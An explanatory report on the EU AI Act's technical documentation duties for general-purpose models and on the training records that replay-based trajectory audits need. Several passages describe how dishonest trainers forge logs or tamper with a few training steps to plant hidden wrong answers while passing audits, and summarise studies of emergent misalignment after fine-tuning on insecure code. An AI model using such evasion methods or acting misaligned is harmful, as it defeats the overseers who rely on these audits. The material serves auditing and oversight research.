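# EU AI Act technical documentation for general-purpose models and what a training trajectory audit needs

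## What do the EU rules ask for, and what is a trajectory audit?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024) requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to write technical documentation about them. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from a large amount of data, can do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into other firms' systems. For the training part of the documentation, a company has to supply a description of the training run, in text and figures written by its staff. A trajectory audit examines how a model changed during that run, and it needs material that the run itself produced, such as saved copies of the partly trained model and a record of which data went in at which point. A company could delete all of this material and still write a full and accurate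 description.

### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, billions of them in current models. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the model on a batch, which is a small portion of the data, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights, which completes one step. A large run consists of tens of thousands of steps, sometimes more than a million.

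How far the weights move at each step depends on the learning rate. Engineers vary it over the run according to a schedule, typically a short rise at the start and then a long decline. Most optimizers also have a memory. Adam, the best known, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to size the next change. In symbols, a step looks like this:

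(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = F(wₜ, sₜ, Bₜ, ηₜ, rₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at step t, sₜ for the optimizer's memory, Bₜ for the batch, ηₜ for the learning rate and rₜ for any random numbers the step uses. F is the training code, running on particular hardware. Showing how a model got from one set of weights to the next requires a record of each of these terms or a way to reconstruct it.

Developers usually divide training into two phases. In pre-training, which normally takes most of the data, the model learns to predict text, images or sound from a very large collection of examples. Post-training makes the model usable. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pre-training data exists before the run starts and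 may well exist afterwards, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training data during the run, and the attempts and their scores are lost after each step unless the developer stores them.

### What a run can leave behind

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints because long runs use thousands of chips, chips fail, and without a recent copy they would lose all the work so far in a crash. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so developers routinely delete the old ones.

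With a checkpoint, an auditor can run the half-trained model and test it like any other. But the weights are only one term in the formula, so to resume the training exactly as it went, the auditor needs the full training state, which is the checkpoint plus the optimizer's memory, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.

The data order is the record of which training examples the model was trained on at each step. A list of datasets doesn't show whether a particular document came in the first week or the last, and two runs over the same collection, shuffled differently, pass through different weights. The run configuration specifies F by recording the rest of the set-up: code version, settings, schedules, random seeds, hardware and software.

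The last item is the log, a running record of measurements and events. It typically holds the loss at each step, along with crashes, restarts and interventions by engineers. When the loss jumps suddenly, engineers sometimes roll the run back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that came just before the jump. A good log records the abandoned steps, which leave no obvious trace in the final weights.

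### What a trajectory audit adds

Auditors of a finished model can ask it questions, run benchmarks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and, if they have the weights, study its internal workings or search for memorised text. These methods examine the model as it is now and give only indirect evidence of its history.

Suppose two finished models both refuse to help with a cyberattack. One never learned the relevant skills, while the other learned them in pre-training and was then trained to refuse in post-training. Tests on the finished models may reveal this difference if the testers try hard enough to get past the refusals, but they may also miss it. An auditor who has checkpoints from before post-training can tell the two apart much more easily by testing those earlier versions.

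A trajectory audit uses the records of the training run as well as the finished model. It can check whether the run happened as the company described, with the stated data and compute. It can also find out when a behaviour appeared and what in the training produced it. These two purposes need overlapping but not identical records, and neither is possible if the provider kept only the final weights and a written account.

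EU law does not define the term "trajectory audit". The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers, uses the word "trajectories" in its provisions on safety reporting, but there it means step-by-step transcripts of what a model wrote and did during an evaluation. A provider can hand over many such transcripts without disclosing anything about how the model's weights changed in training.

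### Who owes what to whom

The duties fall on the provider, which Article 3 of the Act defines as the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text. An American or Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU is also a provider.

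According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, a firm that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only the modification. A model's training history can therefore be spread over several companies, and on this reading, later training that stays under the one-third threshold may have no provider who must document it.

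The supervisor is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under Article 3, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the distinction makes little legal difference.

Most of the relevant requirements are in two articles. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models in general. The wording of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires them to draw up technical documentation for the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", keep it up to date, and supply it to the authorities on request. Annex XI sets the minimum content, from architecture and data to compute and energy use. Providers must also give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence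 are exempt from the requirements for technical documentation and downstream information if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Article 55 also requires providers of models in that top group to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must assess systemic risks that may stem from the model's development as well as its use.

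Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act until a model reaches the market, and the documentation duty in the Code applies when a provider places the model on the market. By then, most or all of the training run is over. The provider can still write a description from notes and staff members' memories, but it can at best recreate a missing checkpoint from the third week of pre-training by running the training again, and only if the other records survive.

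### The Code of Practice and its legal weight

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency Chapter turns the general documentation duty into a form to fill in, the Model Documentation Form. The form covers Section 1 of Annex XI and all of Annex XII, which lists what downstream firms must receive, according to the copy of the *Transparency Chapter* on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk and covers Section 2 of Annex XI, which concerns only those models. The form marks who each item is for, and the authorities see the items meant for them only after the AI Office requests them and states the legal basis and purpose.

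Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published, and providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Following a harmonised standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity with the obligations that the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption. Its signatories recognise in the introductory text that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can accept that a company follows the Code and still find that it has broken the Act.

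The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 that is officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made this status clearer. The Commission could previously approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it general validity across the Union. The Omnibus removed that power on the ground that such codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, but under the Omnibus's recitals, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

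### Compute thresholds

Two numbers decide which duties a model attracts, and both count the arithmetic operations used in training. They differ in legal force.

The lower threshold, 10²³ operations, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which treat a model above it as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so a model above the threshold may not qualify if it lacks generality, and a model below it may qualify if it is general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still reported 10²³ as the current threshold on 30 July 2026.

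The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵. Under Article 51(2), a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can easily happen before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

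A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes. A model with one billion weights reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with a hundred billion weights reaches 10²⁵ after the same number of tokens.

The Commission has to adjust the higher threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it may yet do so. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, citing an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

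### Dates of application

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under Article 101 until 2 August 2026, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a mirror of the consolidated articles, shows. The Commission's powers to request information and obtain access to models began on the same date. During the first year, the AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period is over, and the Commission can now enforce the duties in full.

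Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Some will be documenting training runs that ended several years earlier, using whatever material they happened to keep.

The Omnibus did not change Annex XI, the 10²⁵ threshold or the three August dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but in the chapter on general-purpose models it changed only the paragraph on assessing codes of practice.

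## What records let an auditor check that a training run happened as described?

An auditor can check a description of a training run by replay, which means repeating parts of the run and comparing the results with what the trainer saved at the time. Replay works because a training step is a calculation, so the same code with the same inputs should produce the same next weights. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor normally repeats a sample of short segments. The trainer's records therefore have to be complete enough for the auditor to re-run any segment on its own.

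In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed the method that most later research builds on. They intended it for two non-regulatory uses, settling who trained a stolen model and checking the work of untrusted computers in a shared training job. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, by Berghoff (2020) of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, had described a similar scheme ten months earlier and listed the records it needs.

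### How replay works

The schemes differ in detail, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Every k steps, the trainer saves the full training state. For each step in between, the trainer records which examples went in and which settings applied.
2. The trainer makes a hash record of all this and publishes it or lodges it with a third party.
3. Once the trainer can no longer change the hash record, the auditor draws segments at random.
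4. For each drawn segment, the trainer hands over the saved state at the start, the data, and the saved state at the end. The auditor checks these files against the hash record.
5. The auditor loads the start state, runs the k steps on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. To avoid handling thousands of separate hashes, the trainer can arrange them in a hash tree. A program hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. The auditor needs to have kept only that final hash. With 10,000 checkpoints, the trainer can then prove that a particular checkpoint belongs to the tree by supplying about 14 other hashes.

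The auditor has to draw segments after the hashes are recorded, because a trainer who knew the selection in advance could train those segments honestly and invent the rest. A trainer can also hash an invented checkpoint as easily as a real one, so the auditor has to replay the training to expose it.

For the comparison at the end, Jia and colleagues use a simple acceptance test:

d(w′ₜ₊ₖ, wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

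Here w′ₜ₊ₖ stands for the weights the auditor recomputed, wₜ₊ₖ for the weights the trainer saved, d for a measure of the distance between them, and δ for the tolerance. The auditor has to set δ in advance, and the right value depends on the hardware, model, data and segment length. Jia and colleagues remark that the law could prescribe acceptable values for δ and how many segments to check.

The auditor also has to check that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the released model. Otherwise a trainer could submit genuine segments from one run and release the model from another. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this gap in its own protocol. The hashes are enough for this check.

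An auditor also needs to check the weights the run started from. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test can show whether they look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that model, which may have to come from another company.

### What goes wrong when a record is missing

To replay training from a checkpoint, an auditor needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights. If the auditor has only the weights from step 50,000 and resets Adam's running averages to zero, the recomputed weights won't match the saved ones even if the trainer did everything as described, so the auditor can't tell whether the description is true. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) therefore save the full training state at every checkpoint, together with the position in the learning-rate schedule.

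An auditor can't re-run even one training step without knowing the data order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay the run. Most steps each used 1,152 of the run's nearly 100 million text sequences, and no auditor could guess which. Keeping the dataset and the seed that shuffled it may not be enough. In ordinary training software, the order also depends on how many chips share the work, so the same seed can give a different order on a different cluster. Gensyn wrote a data loader whose order depends only on the seed and the list of data files.

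The auditor also needs the training data, at least for the segments drawn for checking. Jia and colleagues let a trainer withhold a private dataset until the draw, provided the trainer has hashed it beforehand. Without those hashes, the trainer could later try to make up data that fits the saved weights. In a run that goes through its data once, checking 3% of the steps means disclosing about 3% of the data.

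Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in many models, switch off a random part of the network at each step (dropout). If the auditor's random numbers differ from the trainer's, dropout switches off different parts and the weights diverge at once. Knowing the seed may not be enough, since an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. The auditor therefore also needs to know which generator the trainer used, or needs one that produces the same sequence on all hardware, such as the one Gensyn built.

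The code version also matters, and differences between versions can be easy to overlook. Gensyn's training program skipped five steps whenever the gradient exceeded a set limit, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. An auditor whose code lacked that rule would apply ten updates that the original run skipped, and would report a mismatch even though there was no fraud.

If the trainer kept everything except the intermediate checkpoints, an auditor can still replay the run, but only from the beginning. Berghoff calls this complete verification. It gives the strongest assurance and requires as much computing as the original run. Hashes of the missing checkpoints would show where the two runs first differ, but an auditor can't resume training from a hash.

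A log of losses and gradient statistics cannot replace the checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 small networks, some honestly and some fraudulently. In one kind of fraud, the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of earlier genuine measurements. Re-running segments of the training exposed these logs, but none of the statistical detectors they tried could identify them. Even the best detector rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

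### How many segments the auditor has to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, each random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true one. The chance that q checks catch at least one false segment is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)^q

If 1% of the segments are altered and the auditor checks 300, the chance of missing every altered segment is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the auditor catches at least one about 95% of the time. The formula doesn't include the total number of segments, so 300 checks give nearly the same assurance for a run of 100,000 segments as for one of 10,000. The more finely the trainer divides the run, the smaller the share of it the auditor has to check.

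Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on runs in which the trainer had skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the training, drawing ten segments from each run. According to the formula, at most 35% of the runs that skipped 10% should escape detection, and 31–49% did, depending on the type of network. For runs that skipped 30%, the limit was 3%, and 2–4% escaped. For runs that skipped 50%, the limit was 0.1%, and none escaped. The match is reasonable, given that each figure comes from only 45 runs.

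Small alterations are much harder to catch. If one segment in 10,000 is false, an auditor who checks 300 has a 3% chance of finding it, and would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance. In Berghoff's example, the trainer has falsified five of 2,500 segments, and an auditor who checks 50 misses all five about 90% of the time.

A small alteration to a training run can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with 100 of 10,000 training steps for each of ten chosen inputs, and the model gave the wrong answer they wanted in all ten cases. An image classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the tampering. Berghoff points out that a trainer can also understate the number of steps in a segment and pack a lot of undeclared training into it, so a false segment may account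 for far more of the model's training than its share of the records suggests.

Auditors can try to improve on random sampling by checking unusual parts of the run first. Jia and colleagues check the segments in which the weights moved most. Xia and colleagues mix random draws with extra draws from steps where the reported loss or the size of the update is unusual. They tested this on a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, aiming for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step. When five steps had used four times the declared learning rate, 12 guided draws were as effective as 37 random ones, and the audit took about half the time. When the trainer had skipped five updates instead, the extra draws went to the wrong steps, the auditor needed 46 draws, and the audit took 38% longer. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers using their knowledge of which steps had been altered, which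 a real auditor wouldn't have.

### When honest replays disagree

An honest replay on different hardware often doesn't give the trainer's result, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. Training chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips split them differently. The discrepancies are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software, seed and deterministic settings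 on three types of NVIDIA chip and got three different models.

This is why Jia and colleagues need a tolerance, which a dishonest trainer can exploit. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers showed that a cheater with few resources could forge logs that pass the *Proof-of-Learning* check.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the numerical differences between chips rather than tolerate them. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. They usually get the same number after rounding, but when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two representable numbers, one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction in these cases, and the auditor copies it.

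The two runs then match exactly, and the parties can compare hashes instead of whole sets of weights. If the final hashes differ, they search the hash tree by halves until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge has to recompute only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is right.

The method produced identical weights for every pairing of the three chip types, for an image network with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run, so the method suits disputes better than routine checks.

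Xia and colleagues also require an exact match, but the auditor must use the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. Their ReplayAudit system checks fine-tuning in which the original weights stay fixed and the trainer adds a small set of new ones. In the main demonstration, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted three deviations: a false loss figure at step 19, a false figure for the size of the update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51.

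The verification program drew ten steps at random. It passed the first seven it examined, then rejected step 35, where the logged update was zero and the replayed update was about 0.085, and stopped. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two deviations, so the test shows that replay can detect all three but not that a random audit would find them all. Training took 363 seconds. The audit took about 145 seconds and replayed 34 steps, some more than once. That is a large share of the training time, though ten draws would take a much smaller share of a longer run.

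In further tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every one matched to the last bit. The settings that make this possible slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length. An auditor using this approach needs access to whatever chips the trainer used.

Su and colleagues keep a tolerance but apply it to gradients. After replaying a segment, the auditor computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at the recomputed weights and once at the saved ones, and examines how the differences are spread across individual weights. Honest runs done beforehand on several types of chip show how large these differences normally get. The detailed comparison is meant to catch large changes to a few weights, which a single overall distance can conceal.

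Across ten chip types and four models, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps when the set-up stayed the same, and at most 1.1% of honest intervals when it changed. It detected every instance of four ordinary kinds of cheating, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch. OVIG does much better than a weight-distance test when the saved states are far apart. With 2,000 steps between them, targeted tampering with a 4-billion-weight language model succeeded every time under the weight-distance test and never under OVIG.

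Saving states less often also reduces storage. For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues estimate that saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Five auditors who each check 5% of that run would add 14.3% to the computation. These estimates are for a run that trains only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. They also leave out the honest calibration runs, which the auditor may have to repeat after a substantial change to the model, training method or hardware.

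SciCheck shows that a loose tolerance can let a fabricated run pass. Nguyen and colleagues score a segment by dividing the distance between the recomputed and saved weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so a trainer who did no work scores 1. For one type of network, honest replays varied so much that the tolerance rose as high as 0.84. One fabricated run passed even though the auditor had selected a partly false segment. The trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, which gave a score of 0.58, below the limit of 0.65.

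Overall, the system rejected 94% to 96% of dishonest runs and up to 4.4% of honest ones, on networks of at most 500,000 weights. The audit took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the auditor trains a reference model for comparison. Replaying the segments took under 1.5 seconds.

### How far replay is from the largest models

OPEN-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues presented in September 2026, is much larger, with 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it from scratch on 400 billion tokens in about 28 days, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. The company released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Its calculation library, RepOps, does every sum in a fixed order on every supported type of hardware, so an outsider can repeat any step on one ordinary machine and should get exactly the published result. No individual could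 repeat the whole run that way, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps.

Exactness made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and hashing took about another 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B scores lower on most benchmarks. Combining results across machines in a fixed order also took 3.5 times as long as the usual method with six machines, the most that Donaghy and colleagues tried, whereas the largest runs use thousands of chips.

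By the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. This is about 1/26 of the lower EU threshold of 10²³ and about 1/2,600 of the higher threshold of 10²⁵. The largest current training runs exceed the higher threshold.

Spot checks would take only a small fraction of the computation used in such a run, but that is still a large amount. If a trainer divides a run of 10²⁵ operations into 10,000 segments, checking 300 of them takes 3 × 10²³ operations, more than it takes to train many general-purpose models. Smaller segments would reduce the computation but require more checkpoints. In the number format that Gensyn used, a full training state takes about 10 bytes per weight, so each checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes a terabyte, and 10,000 checkpoints take 10 petabytes. In 2020, Berghoff put the size of a checkpoint for the large networks of the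 time at 2 gigabytes at most.

All four systems from 2026 also replay training on data that existed before the run. For reinforcement learning, an auditor would also need the model's stored attempts and their scores, or would have to reproduce the model's outputs and the grader's decisions exactly.

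## What records show when and why a model acquired a behaviour?

Replaying a training run can confirm that it happened as described, but doesn't show what the model learned during it. To find out when a behaviour appeared, an auditor can run the same test on each saved checkpoint in order. Finding out why it appeared takes more records, because the auditor has to connect the change to particular training data.

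Most public research of this kind relies on a few fully open models, since commercial developers rarely publish intermediate checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the release of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and 154 checkpoints each. All learned from public text in a known order, and a script reconstructs the batch for any step. *OLMo* (2024) describes a similar release from the Allen Institute for AI, with more than 500 checkpoints, the full log of training measurements, and tools for looking up the data used at each step.

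### Dating a behaviour

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured when Pythia, OLMo and other open models with up to 13 billion weights learned 91 small skills. Some skills were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined two or more simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, from at most the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar even in models with different training data, and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

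However, the dates depend on the definition. When Liu and colleagues instead looked for when each model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the agreement between models fell substantially. An auditor therefore has to fix the threshold before looking at the results.

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to follow almost step by step. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second copy on secure code for comparison. Each run took about 40 steps, with a checkpoint every four or five. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 unfinished sentences unrelated to code, and another AI model scored the completions. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code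 copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, which used different random seeds. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no significant misalignment at step 8, when it had learned 93% of the coding task in one run and all of it in the other. For the other model, Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A weaker effect may have begun earlier without the test detecting it. Because the timing varied between two runs of the same model, an auditor needs checkpoints from the run that produced the released model, and a new run with another seed is a poor substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein could not date the change in GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide checkpoints.

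It is harder to establish whether a behaviour appeared suddenly, because the scoring can make gradual learning look like a jump. For example, if a task counts as solved only when the model gets five words in a row right, a steady rise in single-word accuracy from 50% to 70% to 90% moves the task score from 3% to 17% to 59%. An auditor who tracks only the task score would mistake this steady progress for a breakthrough.

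Measurements of the weights can also mislead. An earlier study linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the direction the weights were moving. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They found a sharp turn around step 200 of the first phase, but none when the safe advice made the model behave well again.

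The recovery seemed fast, taking only about 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They could date the recovery from the checkpoints, but they needed the training data to explain it.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps of 1,000 documents each, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The model fails a test at step 40,000 and passes it at step 45,000. The behaviour appeared between those two checkpoints, while the model trained on 5 million documents. The auditor can't tell whether the behaviour took 50 steps to develop or all 5,000. A behaviour that appeared at step 41,000 and vanished by step 44,000 would not show up in any checkpoint. Saving every 500 steps would narrow the window to 500,000 documents but would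 need ten times the storage.

This limit affects published studies. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports tests on six checkpoints of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights. One test checked whether the model had learned not to copy a label from the prompt when every label there appeared only once. It still gave a label in 60% to 73% of cases at the first three checkpoints, and in 3% to 17% at the last three. The change therefore happened between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, but the tested checkpoints can't narrow that range. In the 7-billion-weight version, the rate was already down to 17% at the first tested checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens, so the tests don't show when the change began.

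Developers can save checkpoints more often when they expect the model to change quickly. The small OLMo 2 model now has a separate series of 37 checkpoints from early training, about 2 billion tokens apart over the first 76 billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this series.

An auditor who has the full training state can also fill a gap between checkpoints by rerunning that stretch of training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, needed checkpoints closer together than the public OLMo 2 ones. They resumed the 7-billion-parameter model from steps 2,000 and 3,000 and saved new checkpoints 150 steps later. Repeated runs from the same state on the same data gave different results, which they attributed to spreading the work across several chips. Without the exact methods that replay systems use, a recreated checkpoint may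 differ from the original.

The checkpoints also have to cover every stage of training. Many developers now add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data between pre-training and post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well models write step-by-step instructions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 10.4 at the end of pre-training, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. Pre-training checkpoints alone would not show the gains from the two later stages.

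A finished model can combine several branches of training. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the OLMo developers ran mid-training several times with different data orders, and for the 7- and 13-billion-weight models they merged the weights from several of these runs. An auditor tracing such a model needs every branch and a record of how the developers combined them.

A checkpoint's score on a test for a dangerous capability can also understate how close the model is to having it. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did worse on reasoning tests than models trained on just 20 or 40 billion tokens with a complete learning-rate schedule. The first checkpoint to pass the test therefore shows that the model had the capability by then, but the model may have acquired it earlier.

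### Tracing a behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples produced a particular output. One widely used method is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It starts from a single training step. If the step uses training example z, the loss on a test example z′ falls by approximately

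ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

ηₜ is the learning rate, wₜ the weights, and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss on an example. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive result means that the change that improved the model on z also improved it on z′, and a negative result means that training on z made the model worse on z′.

The full method adds up this quantity over every step that used z. That requires the data order, to know which steps those were, and the weights at each of them, which nobody stores for a large run. Garima and colleagues therefore also give a practical version that sums over k saved checkpoints:

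TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), for i = 1 to k

Suppose a model has two weights and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the learning rate is 0.1, the training example's gradient is (2, 1) and the test example's is (1, 1). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives a contribution of 0.3. At the second checkpoint, the learning rate is 0.05 and the gradients are (1, −1) and (1, 2). The dot product is −1, so the contribution is −0.05. The total is 0.25, so by this estimate the training example helped. An auditor with only the second checkpoint would conclude that it did harm.

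The practical formula uses the checkpoints, the learning rate at each one, and the text of the training example, but not the order of the data. Garima and colleagues regard this as an improvement in one sense, because the order would be different in another run anyway. But an auditor who wants to know what happened in one particular run loses information. If the same document appeared early and late in training, the full method almost certainly gives the two copies different scores, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, while the practical formula gives them the same score.

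The checkpoint formula also produces a score for a document that the model never saw. Garima and colleagues interpret this score as the effect the example would have had at each checkpoint. A high score is therefore not evidence that the provider used the document, so the auditor has to use the data records to establish whether it did. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. An accurate version of the step-by-step method for Adam would need the optimizer's state as well.

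Garima and colleagues changed the labels on 10% of the images in a training set, then ranked all the images by how much training on each one changed the model's loss on that same image. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of the ranking, against less than half with two rival methods. In a small network for recognising digits, a checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the step-by-step calculation than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Weighting all checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, gave similar results, so the learning rate is the least necessary of the records this method uses.

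These networks were tiny by current standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Yet *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation.

### Changing the data and running it again

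An attribution score is an estimate. A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to change the suspect data and repeat the training from a point before the behaviour appeared.

Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia to study gender bias. For four models, they loaded the checkpoint and optimizer state from 7% before the end of training, then reran the rest on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model they also reran the last 21% this way. The models became less likely to match occupations with the stereotypical gender, and the largest of the four, with 6.9 billion weights, switched to favouring the opposite of the stereotype. Because everything else stayed the same, they could attribute the change to the pronouns. If they had compared two models trained on different datasets, they would have had to rule out many other possible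 explanations.

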